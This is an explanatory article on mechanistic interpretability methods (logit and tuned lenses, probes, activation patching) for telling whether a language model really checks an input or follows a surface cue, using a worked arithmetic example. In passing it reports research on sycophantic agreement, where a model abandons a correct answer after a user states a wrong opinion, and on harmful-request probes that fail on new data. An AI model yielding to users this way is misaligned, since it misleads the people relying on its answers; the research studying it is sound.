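# Whether traces of a language model's computation show how it decides or only surface patterns

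## Tracing a decision and telling a real check from a surface cue

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. People now ask these models to judge things as well as to write, such as whether a proof holds, whether a program has a bug, or whether someone has added up a bill correctly. The model produces each verdict through billions of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain those operations in terms a person can follow. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, contrast it with behavioural methods, which treat the model as a black box and study only how its outputs vary with its inputs.

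Researchers often make a trace, a record of the model's intermediate states between an input and its answer. They compare traces for two nearly identical inputs, one of which contains a mistake, and look for the processing stage at which the decision starts to differ. The model may have checked its input and found the mistake at that stage, or it may have reacted to a surface cue, a feature of the wording or numbers that usually accompanies a mistake. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how the model works internally and a careful choice of which two inputs to compare.

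### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for building large language models. It first splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, in some models, single digits, so that "13" becomes two tokens. A lookup table then replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, but lets the parts of the model pass information to one another by taking input from it and adding output to it.

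A layer is one of the successive stages through which every token passes, and it has two kinds of part. Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position a head computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one, mixes the vectors it finds there according to the weights, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the local residual stream. By this route the position of the word "apples" can come to hold information about a sum printed earlier in the sentence. The other part is the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron; many authors write "feedforward network"), which transforms the vector at each position on its own and adds the result back. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the whole layer as a sum:

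state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ − 1 + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Layers add to the stream without overwriting it, so information persists until a later part cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out, and a state can hold a fact that nothing downstream uses. Attention reaches only backwards, so only the last position has access to the entire input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to look there for any computation that depends on the full prompt. The layers also run in order, so a head in layer 10 can use what layers 1 to 9 have added, at its own position or at earlier ones, but nothing from later layers. To compare a printed sum with the right one, a model therefore needs the right one in the stream before the comparison.

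After the final layer, the unembedding matrix converts the state at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Suppose the prompt ends with "The solution is" and the candidates are "valid" and "invalid". The logit difference is the model's score for one of these answers minus its score for the other. Softmax exponentiates every logit and divides by the same total, so the total drops out of any comparison between two tokens:

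log P(invalid) − log P(valid) = logit(invalid) − logit(valid)

*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) cites this equality as the reason for using the measure. A logit difference of 2 in favour of "invalid" makes it about 7.4 times as probable as "valid". The measure isn't affected by anything that raises both words' logits by the same amount, such as a sentence structure that requires an adjective. Because the final state is a sum, the logit difference can be split into a contribution from each head and each MLP, leaving aside a rescaling step just before the unembedding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the process as iterative refinement rather than a single leap, so it is reasonable to ask at which layer a decision appears.

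### Two meanings of "step"

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it yields one token. To write a paragraph, the model runs a forward pass for every token, with its own earlier output as part of the input. A paper on a model's "steps" may therefore mean the layers inside one forward pass, which work on vectors, or the sentences in the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) informally defines a written step as a stretch of text between newlines or punctuation marks. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) chose the sentence as their unit because they found the framework of a single forward pass too fine-grained for models that consume their own output.

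Information inside a forward pass moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it on the next pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds on this fact. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can perform without going through an interpretable intermediate such as a written token. For an ordinary transformer, the paper's upper bound on this depth grows in proportion to the number of layers and only logarithmically with the length of the text. A long derivation therefore has to pass through the written reasoning at some point, while adding two single digits is short enough to happen entirely between one token and the next, with no written record.

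A model can also write that it is checking something when its layers carry out no check. Bogdan and colleagues sort sentences into eight functions, including self-checking, and use a language model to assign the labels from the text. "Let me verify that 5 + 8 is 13" would get the self-checking label because of its wording. Determining whether any layer compared anything while the model produced that sentence requires evidence from the layers.

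### Why the inputs come in pairs

A single trace reflects too many things at once. The model's state at the end of a sentence about apples reflects that the text is in English, is about fruit, contains digits, looks like schoolwork, and much more. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show how comparison with a second prompt narrows this down. Their starting prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" isolates the parts of the model that handle the landmark. Comparing it with the Italian version isolates the parts that handle the prompt's language and may miss those that recall the fact. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" isolates the parts that determine which attribute of the landmark the model recalls.

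Input variants are inputs that differ in one controlled respect. Comparing them cancels out whatever they share, which isolates the effect of the difference but hides components that respond only to the shared part. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, comparing prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden will find components that handle the difference between the two people, but it will miss components that represent only that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for one.

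Once the variants are ready, a researcher can compare two inputs and look for the divergence layer, where a stated measure first separates the model's decisions on them. This layer is also called the critical, handoff or transition layer. The measure has to be stated because the logit difference and a classifier that reads the model's states may first separate the same pair at different layers.

It is hard to design a contrast that changes only one thing. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gives a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option, and tests whether the model's later explanation of its answer draws on that hint. The experiment's contrast changes both which option the hint names and whether the hint agrees with the model's answer, so either change could explain a positive result. Eftekharizadeh reports both explanations.

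### Jane's apples

A real check is a computation that works out what the input should satisfy, compares the input with it, and bases the verdict on the result. A surface cue is a feature of the input that correlates with the right verdict but does not establish it. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models detect arithmetic errors, uses a word problem that separates the two well. A written solution adds 5 and 8 and then states how many apples Jane has. The sum and the final answer can each be right (13) or wrong (16), which makes four possible solutions.

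One model could check a sum's two printed results by recomputing the sum and comparing both results with its own answer. Another might only check whether the two printed results match each other.

| Solution | Model that recomputes the sum | Model that compares the printed results |
|---|---|---|
| "5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples" | accepts | accepts |
| "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples" | rejects | rejects |
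| "5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples" | rejects | rejects |
| "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples" | rejects | accepts |

The obvious pair to compare in an experiment is the correct solution and the one that prints 16 and then 13. They differ in a single digit, which changes both whether the sum is true and whether the printed results agree. Both models therefore change their verdict between the two solutions, and in each model there must be some layer where the change first shows. Finding that layer tells a researcher something about where the verdict forms, but the finding fits either model equally well.

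The solution with 16 in both places separates the truth of the sum from the agreement between the two numbers. Compared with the correct solution, it makes the sum false but keeps the numbers in agreement, so only the model that recomputes the sum changes its verdict. The solution that prints 16 and then 13 also has a false sum, but its numbers disagree, so between these two solutions only the model that compares the numbers changes its verdict. The first pair differs in two digits instead of one, but it is still the better controlled test of whether the model responds to the truth of the sum, because differing in "one respect" has to mean differing in one property that could determine the verdict.

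This is an example of a wider pattern in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data drawn from the same source as the training data but fail when conditions change. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) formalizes the idea for robots that follow instructions in words. The task T and an irrelevant visual cue Z are statistically dependent in training, so a policy can succeed by following Z. Pairing the cue that used to go with task A with the instruction for task B shows which one the robot follows. For Jane's apples, T is whether the arithmetic is true, Z is whether the printed results agree, and the fourth solution is the crossed case.

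Collecting a thousand more solutions, each containing a single error, would not make the two models easier to tell apart, because they agree on every one. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) makes the more general point that whether anyone can establish a claim about a mechanism depends on the information distance between the mechanism and the nearest rival that would make the claim false, not just on the amount of data.

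The fourth solution does not exclude every cue either. A model might reject it because the string "5 + 8 = 16" is rare in its training text, or because 16 was the wrong answer throughout the experiment. Items such as 8 + 8, where 16 is correct, would expose a bias against 16. Longer sums are unlikely to appear in the training text, so familiarity would be a poor guide to whether they are correct. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the same kind of test for image classifiers, which finds the smallest meaningful change to an image that flips the classifier's decision. If that change makes a watermark more opaque and leaves the object the same, the classifier may have learned the watermark. Well-chosen variants can remove only the cues that somebody has thought of, which is a good reason to look inside the model as well.

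### What one can claim from a trace

Suppose a model does reject the solution with 16 in both places, and a researcher wants to explain how. The most modest claim is that the relevant information is present in the states, for example that the correct sum, 13, is somewhere in the residual stream. The evidence comes from a readout, a method that translates an intermediate state into words, answers or labels without changing the computation. A common readout is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the states. The probe has to succeed on problems outside its training set. It also needs a baseline, because the digits 5 and 8 are in the stream too, and a powerful enough probe could learn to add them itself. Ferrando and colleagues stress that high accuracy shows a correlation between states and labels but gives no evidence that the model uses what the probe finds. The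 comparing model might well have a 13 in its states that it could use to answer a question about the sum, yet not use it to reach its verdict.

A stronger claim is that the answer depends on the information. Testing this requires changing the state, letting the rest of the computation run, and measuring what happens to the logit difference. The usual method is activation patching, which replaces a state in one run with the state from a run on another input. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain the step from correlation to intervention using the example of refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If a layer's state predicts refusal, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If altering the state changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that intervening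 there affects refusal under the tested conditions. This still doesn't show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

Interventions need controls because inserting almost any foreign state will change the output somewhat. Eftekharizadeh summarizes the distinctions as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used" and proposes counting only the part of an effect that exceeds a matched null. If the intervention moves the state along a direction that represents the correct sum, the null is a direction fitted the same way but with scrambled labels. If the scrambled direction produces the same effect, the effect has nothing to do with the sum. The comparison also has to account for the sizes of the two edits, because a larger edit can have a larger effect regardless of what it represents.

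The strongest claim is that the answer depends on the information because the model performed a check. Showing that the answer depends on the information isn't enough to establish this. The comparing model's verdict also depends on an internal signal, whether the printed results agree, and a well-controlled intervention on that signal would flip the verdict. To support the stronger claim, the evidence must also show what the signal is and how it arose. In the apples problem, it would have to show that the model computes 13 from 5 and 8, that a later stage compares this 13 with the printed results, and that the outcome of the comparison causes the verdict.

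Such an account makes a prediction that the rival does not. If a researcher changes only the model's own worked-out sum from 13 to 16 and leaves the printed text alone, a model that checks against that sum should accept "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples" and reject the correct solution. The same edit in the comparing model should change neither verdict. The edit has to leave the representation of the printed numbers unchanged, or it will disturb the cue along with the sum. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) grades claims about internal features on six levels and reserves the highest for accounts that predict internal and behavioural changes they were not fitted to. This prediction is of that kind if the researcher makes it before running the test.

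A failed test is less informative than a successful one at every level. A probe may fail to find the 13 because it was applied to the wrong layer or designed for the wrong encoding, and an edit may have no effect because it missed the pathway through which the sum affects the verdict. Eftekharizadeh treats a failed test of causal use as showing only that such use is "not established" for the site, strength and measure tested.

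## Reading a decision from the layers without changing them

A language model converts its state into token scores once, after the last layer. A researcher can apply the same step to the state after earlier layers of a finished run, such as layer 5 or layer 20, and see how the scores for "valid" and "invalid" change. Readouts like this take little compute and don't change the run. But each assumes something about how the model stores information, and a wrong assumption can make a decision seem to appear too early, too late or not at all.

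### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist described this early decoding in 2020, in a blog post about the model GPT-2 titled *interpreting GPT*, and named it the logit lens. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models use words that the prompt has told them to avoid, gives the formula:

P_ℓ(X) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))_X

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at the last position after layer ℓ, norm is the rescaling the model applies just before its output step, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and P_ℓ(X) is the resulting probability of token X. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual output. At earlier layers, it estimates what the model would output if it stopped there. Answers of several tokens need an extra rule, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* uses only the first token. Many studies ignore most of the vocabulary. *The Hard Decision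 Layer* (2026), for instance, ranks only the four options of a multiple-choice question at each layer and counts how often the correct one comes first.

The lens works only if an intermediate state already has the format of a final one. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes its output as highly informative in the last third of a network and often gibberish in the early layers, where the stream may hold information about word positions in directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't pick up. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information they rely on may never show up as a top-ranked token. In the problem about Jane's apples, the stream could hold the correct sum in a form that a later attention head can use but the lens doesn't show.

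Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, called the logit lens "often brittle" and added a correction for each layer. The model stays frozen while they train a small map that adjusts the state before decoding. *LatentLens* (2026) writes the map as

adjusted h_ℓ = h_ℓ + W_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ

where W_ℓ is a matrix that starts at zero and b_ℓ is a constant vector. Training minimises the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the lens's output and the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues tested models of up to 20 billion parameters and found the tuned lens more predictive and less biased than the plain one. *Darkness Visible* (2026) measured the difference in a 12-layer model over 204,800 tokens. After the first layer the plain lens ranks the right next token first 3.0% of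 the time and the tuned lens 9.0%. After the seventh layer the figures are 10.8% and 19.0%, and after the last layer both are 39.0%.

The tuned lens's better predictions make it harder to tell at which layer the model decides. The lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it learns to use whatever in an early state predicts that output. If a disagreement between two printed numbers nearly always leads to the verdict "invalid", the lens can learn to output "invalid" from traces of the disagreement, several layers before the model itself makes that connection. An early reading may only show that the state contains information that predicts the verdict.

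Researchers still commonly use the plain lens and often check it against the tuned lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped one for the other in an exploratory test and found little effect on its results. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the two agreed in at least 99.2% of cases on whether a state favours the right answer, though the plain lens agreed only about 75% of the time with Patchscopes, another way of decoding states. *LLM Microscope* (2025) found that neither lens was consistently better at predicting whether a model's answer is correct. *LatentLens* found that, on image tokens, the tuned lens did 1.8 percentage points better in one pair of models and worse in the other three pairs. Researchers also use lens scores in other methods. *PEARL* (2026), a training method for AI agents, finds the first token where an agent's attempts diverge, records how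 strongly each of the last 18 layers supports the token the agent chose, and groups decisions by those 18 numbers.

Any fitted lens also depends on the text used to fit it. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Jacobian lenses, a newer fitted type, by changing only that text and keeping the model's states the same. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, lenses fitted on English and on Chinese gave different top tokens for every prompt, while refitting in the same language changed the top token for at most 10% of prompts. The difference was partly one of vocabulary, because in up to 78% of prompts the two top tokens got their scores mainly from the same underlying feature. A study of verdicts can avoid some of this problem by comparing fixed candidates such as "valid" and "invalid" instead of reading the top token.

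### Probes and what they pick up

A probe doesn't need the state to resemble an output at all. The researcher collects the states at one layer for many inputs, labels each input (say, 1 if the sum is false and 0 if it is true), and fits a classifier. The usual choice is logistic regression:

P(label = 1) = σ(w · h_ℓ + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Training a probe at each layer gives a curve of accuracy by depth. Because a probe can find information in any direction, it can also solve the task in ways that have nothing to do with the model's decision.

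*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well just by memorising which words go with which label. Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, measure how much the probe memorises. The researcher gives each word type a random label, keeps that label wherever the word recurs, and trains the same kind of probe on the random labels. With sums in place of words, "5 + 8" might get a 1 and "6 + 7" a 0. The labels follow no rule, so any success on items that recur comes from memory. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

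A probe with high selectivity may still be reading a surface cue. If the two printed results in a solution disagree whenever the sum is false, a probe that reads the disagreement will do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, as would a probe that reads the truth of the sum. Testing both probes on the solution that prints 16 twice would tell them apart.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect harmful requests from the internal states of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets. On two collections of harmful requests from outside those datasets, accuracy fell to between 0% and 43.4%, so the probes classified most of these requests as harmless.

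Several experiments then showed that the probes had learned to detect instruction patterns and trigger words. A simple classifier that counts words and short word sequences, with no access to any model's states, scored between 84% and 100% on the original data. Wang and colleagues then had a language model turn the harmful requests into harmless ones of the same form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these as harmful and got only 8% to 37% right. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions to break up the instruction pattern, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged harmless questions containing trigger words, such as "How to kill a Python process", 40% to 80% of the time.

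The results by layer show how probes can mislead a researcher who is tracing a decision. On familiar data, probes on the first layer scored between 94.2% and 97.9%, and probes on the middle and last layers scored at least 99.5%. A researcher looking for the depth at which harmful and harmless requests separate would have placed it near the input, before the model had done much more than look up the words. But probes at all three depths failed on new data, with accuracy between 23.3% and 46.0%. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% of the harmful ones correctly, so they could make a distinction that the probes had missed.

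### From two curves to a divergence layer

To find a divergence layer, a researcher runs both input variants, plots the answer's score at each layer, and picks the first layer where the gap between the two curves passes a threshold. This layer sometimes looks easy to pick. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, which uses a 28-layer model, the curves for a forbidden word all stay near zero up to layer 21 and then separate. The word's probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls when the model follows the instruction, but keeps rising when it doesn't.

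Most curves separate more gradually. In an example with invented numbers, a 12-layer model judges two of the solutions to Jane's problem, the correct one and the one that prints 16 twice. Each score is the logit difference in favour of "invalid", computed with the logit lens.

| Layer | Correct solution | Solution with 16 twice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
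| 7 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | −0.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 11 | −1.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 12 | −2.6 | 3.4 | 6.0 |

One researcher might require a gap of more than 1, meaning the odds of "invalid" differ between the two solutions by a factor of more than about 2.7, and choose layer 7. Another might require more than half of the final gap, or more than 3.0, and choose layer 11. Both rules are reasonable, but they identify different stages. At layer 7 the model's state has begun to depend on which solution it read, but both scores are still positive, so the lens would give "invalid" for both. The scores first have opposite signs at layer 10, and by layer 11 the gap has reached most of its final size.

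If a paper reports only "layer 7" or only "layer 11", readers can't see this choice. Reporting the range of thresholds that give the same layer helps. Here, any fixed threshold from 0.4 to just under 1.2 gives layer 7, and any share of the final gap from 45% to just under 80% gives layer 11.

The threshold also needs a baseline, because harmless changes move the curves too. If renaming Jane to Joan produced a gap of 1.3 at layer 7, the 1.2 in the table would mean nothing. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) gives an idea of how common this is. It paired 677 school maths problems with versions that changed only the characters' names or the number format ("$5" became "5 dollars"), and defined the divergence layer as the earliest layer where the top-ranked token under the logit lens differs between the two versions. In Mistral-7B, the average divergence layer was 9.1 for pairs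 where the rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one, and 11.6 for the other pairs. The corresponding averages were 13.0 and 14.7 in Llama-3-8B, and 17.2 and 19.5 in Qwen2.5-7B.

So pairs without such a failure also diverged, only about two layers later. The divergence layer also predicted failure poorly. Its AUC, a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1, was between 0.540 and 0.605 in the three models. A change in the top-ranked token in the middle of a network is weak evidence that a decision has changed.

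Other studies compare the states directly, without mapping them to the vocabulary. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) measures the distance between the final-position states of reworded prompts. The average distance rises from 0.17 at layer 0 to 6.70 at layer 27. Raw distance also grows when the vectors get longer, so this rise doesn't establish a growing disagreement. The paper uses the distances only to choose a layer for a later intervention.

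Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a sharper boundary by grouping states. Three models read a text with ten labelled candidate tokens. In some runs the researchers added a vector for an unrelated concept to the state at one of the ten positions, and the model had to name that position or answer "none". The text was the same in every run, so the models could not infer the answer from its wording. When a vector was added, the models averaged between 44% and 66% correct across six ways of labelling the positions, compared with 10% for a random choice among the ten.

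At each layer, Zou and colleagues clustered the states at the last position with K-means, which groups nearby vectors without using labels. They matched clusters to positions on one set of runs and tested the match on another. In every model, accuracy rose sharply between two adjacent layers, and they call the layer where this happens the transition layer. It was layer 24 in Qwen3-4B, layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 29 in Gemma-3-12B. A different measure on the same runs showed that, before this layer, states from runs where the model would name a position had already begun to separate from states where it would answer "none". The depth at which a model detects the change therefore depends on whether detection means distinguishing change from no change or locating the change.

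### When readouts disagree about the same answer

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave models short texts that contradict common sense, such as one stating that smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked yes/no questions about cause and effect. They trained a probe on items that fit common sense, froze it, and applied it to 80 items that do not. In each of eight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe recovered the answer supported by the text with at least 0.969 accuracy. The models' own yes/no answers had an accuracy of only 0.350 to 0.525. The logit lens, applied to intermediate states, reached 0.500 to 0.583, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

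The two readouts are compatible because the lens can show only what lies along the output directions for "Yes" and "No", while the probe can use any direction. Someone who relied on the lens would conclude that the models never computed the answer, rather than that they computed it but did not output it, as the probe would suggest.

It is less clear how far to trust the probe. Its control task gave accuracies of about 0.64 to 0.69, well above 0.5, because 13 of the 31 cause-and-effect pairs occur in both training and test items and a probe can memorise those. The probe's selectivity, which is how far its accuracy on the real task exceeds its accuracy on the control, is still 0.302 to 0.361, so memorisation doesn't explain the result. Wording might explain some of it, because when Ding and Zhang trained the probe on one phrasing of the questions and tested it on another, accuracy averaged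 0.672 and in some cases fell to chance. They also acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the format of the question, since one question in each pair asks if A causes B and the other asks if B causes A. In Qwen2.5-7B the probe already scores 0.988 on ordinary items at layer 4, which would be surprisingly early for the model to have finished its causal reasoning.

The models' behaviour is better evidence that they had the answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.263 on an ordinary question about causes, and 0.988 when it had to choose between two labelled options, one for each causal direction. The information could therefore reach the output when the question was asked differently.

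*TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) uses the logit lens to score whole candidate answers at each layer by their average log-probability per token. One question is about the personality of people born in the Year of the Snake. All 15 models end on a false answer, an astrological stereotype, although one candidate truthfully denies any connection between zodiac signs and personality. For each model, Ranade finds the layer where the leading candidate's margin is largest relative to the overall uncertainty. The truthful answer leads at that layer in twelve models. The layer is 3 in three of them, including Llama-3.3-70B, and as late as 31 in Qwen3-30B, so a researcher who looked for the truthful answer at one layer fixed in advance would miss it in many of these models.

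The early peaks may be weaker evidence than they seem, because the logit lens is least reliable in early layers. Ranade also asks where Vestfold was born, and the truthful answer, "Vestfold", is strongest in the earliest layers. That word is in the question, so the lens could just be picking up the input. Ranade excludes the state before the first layer from the search for this reason.

TRACE also corrects answers, and one of its rules uses that state. In six of the models, when the final layer doesn't clearly favor one of the candidates and they differ along a single dimension, TRACE reverts to the scores from before any attention head or MLP has run. On a benchmark of two-choice questions about summaries, this raised the accuracy of Phi-4-Reasoning from 26% to 56%, where guessing gives 50%. No layer had processed the text at that point, so the gain must come from properties of the candidates'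 wording or from undoing a bias in the final layer. Across all models and benchmarks, TRACE improves accuracy by an average of 12.26 percentage points. Its layer scores are therefore useful for correcting answers, but the improvement doesn't show that the models computed the true answers and then discarded them.

### Whether the model uses what a readout finds

A model may not use the information a probe finds, even when the probe passes every control. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials where a model had to return one value among competing ones and returned the wrong one. In one condition, a probe on the final layer picked the right value in 73.9% of these failures, 37 times the chance rate, so the right value was often still available at the end of the computation.

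*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests whether the features a probe reads are the ones a model uses to answer. It uses a separately trained network to split the model's states into directions, called features. It then ranks the features by how closely they align with a probe for true and false statements, and again by how important they are to the model's own true/false output. Removing features that rank high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that rank high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading far more than removing the shared features did, even though it flipped fewer answers.

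Defenders of readouts reasonably reply that researchers can test a readout by intervening on the part of the model it identifies. Zou and colleagues did this after locating the transition layer. In each model, they found one or two attention heads in that layer whose outputs mattered most for naming the correct position. When they redirected these heads' attention to a different candidate, that candidate's position became the most frequent answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. So the layer they had identified from the clusters helps determine the answer.

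The tuned lens predicts a model's final output better than the plain logit lens does, but in one such test it was worse at finding where to intervene. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) searched all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B for the one where adding a vector to the state most raised the probability of the intended output. The plain lens picked that layer or one nearly as good for four of five families of tasks, and the tuned lens did so for only one. On arithmetic, the plain lens picked the best layer, 23, while the tuned lens picked layer 25, where the intervention had a slightly negative effect.

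Deleting the probe's direction w from the state and checking whether the model's answers change is a test that is easier to misinterpret, because other directions may carry the same information. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed the directions that seemed to encode which language a text is in. The original probe's accuracy dropped close to chance in some settings, but a newly trained probe still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends training a new probe after every deletion. If the new probe succeeds, we can't infer from unchanged answers whether the model needs the information. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a new probe still scored 0.91 to 1.00 after deletion at layer 24, so the paper calls its result uninterpretable rather than negative. *Refit the Probe* also found, in every pretrained model it tested, that the layer where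 a probe performs best is not the layer where deleting its direction does the most damage.

The interventions in *Causal Tongue-Tie* gave mixed results. Pushing the state along a single direction for the causal answer changed the accuracy of the yes/no answers by at most 0.025. Replacing the whole state at layer 27 with the state from a matching commonsense item corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers (57.1%). But the model has 28 layers, so the copied state may contain little more than the other item's finished answer.

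A readout that passes its test can still miss an important part of the computation. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies science questions that a model answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens gives all four options about equal probability up to layer 16, after which the model's eventual answer becomes more probable than the others. Activation patching confirmed that the model retrieves an answer at that depth, but also showed that the user's opinion affects the outcome from about layer 12, in a form the lens could not detect. Similarly, a model could finish comparing a printed sum with its own sum several layers before the word "invalid" gains any score, without the lens detecting the comparison.

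## Swapping internal states between two versions of an input

Activation patching can detect a comparison that the logit lens misses, because patching doesn't translate the model's state into words. It tests whether copying in a state from another run changes the answer, whatever format the information is in.

The method requires three runs and two inputs with the same number of tokens, so that every position in one input has a counterpart in the other. For Jane's problem, the model processes the correct solution in the clean run, and the researcher saves the model's internal states. In the corrupted run, the model processes the solution that prints 16 twice. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, except that the researcher replaces the state at one layer and position with the corresponding state saved from the clean run.

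Recovery expresses the result as a share of the difference between the two unpatched runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference, here the score for "valid" minus the score for "invalid". Suppose the clean run gives +3 and the corrupted run gives −2. Patching the last position after layer 14 gives −1.8, so recovery is 0.2 / 5 = 0.04. Patching the same position after layer 17 gives +2.6, so recovery is 4.6 / 5 = 0.92. Patching the last position therefore has almost no effect on the verdict after layer 14, but after layer 17 it restores most of the clean run's logit difference.

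### What the recovery figure depends on

Some studies measure recovery in probability instead of logits, which exaggerates changes near the point where both answers are equally likely. Suppose the clean run gave a logit difference of +8 instead of +3, and a patch moved the difference from −2 to +1. Measured in logits, recovery is 30%. In probability, counting only the two answers, the patch raises "valid" from 12% to 73%. The clean run's value is nearly 100%, so recovery is about 70%. A rule that picks the first layer with recovery above 50% could therefore pick different layers for the two measures.

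Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that patching results can depend heavily on how the corrupted prompt is made and how the effect is measured. They patched the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL while it completed facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and compared the last token of the subject's name with the tokens in the middle of the name. When they corrupted the prompt by substituting another subject, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones in probability, but only 1.22 times in logit difference. When they added random noise to the name instead, the ratios were 1.74 in probability and 0.77 in logit difference, so the last token looked more important by the first measure and less important by the second.

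Measuring the right answer's probability can also miss a component that works against that answer. If the corruption has already pushed the probability close to zero, patching such a component can hardly lower it further. Zhang and Nanda found one head of this kind in GPT-2 small that they could detect by measuring logit difference but not by measuring probability.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that logit difference has a weakness too. A patch can weaken the model's preference for the corrupted input's answer simply by disrupting the corrupted run. In the apples example, a patch that disrupted the model until it had no preference would move the logit difference from −2 to 0, a recovery of 0.4, without restoring anything. Looking at the two logits separately can expose this. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, and they trust logit difference most when the measures disagree.

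The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak in the MLP effects around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL when they used random noise, but it almost disappeared when they substituted a name instead. They found tentative evidence that noise breaks the model's normal mechanism as well as removing information. In a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain heads copy the right name to the output. These heads place an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name on ordinary prompts, but with noise they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide them then helped only about half as much as it did with a substituted name. A real alternative input keeps the model in conditions like those in its training, so there is good reason to prefer pairs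 like the solutions to Jane's problem.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Copying clean states into the corrupted run, often called denoising, tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Copying corrupted states into the clean run, or noising, tests whether the clean state is necessary to keep that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

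Suppose a model accepts a solution only if the printed sum and the final answer both pass a check, and a separate head registers each result. Both checks fail for the solution with 16 twice. If a researcher restores one head's clean output, the model still rejects the solution because the other head still registers a failure. Denoising one head at a time would therefore miss both heads, while noising one at a time would find both, because a single failure inserted into the clean run makes the model reject the solution.

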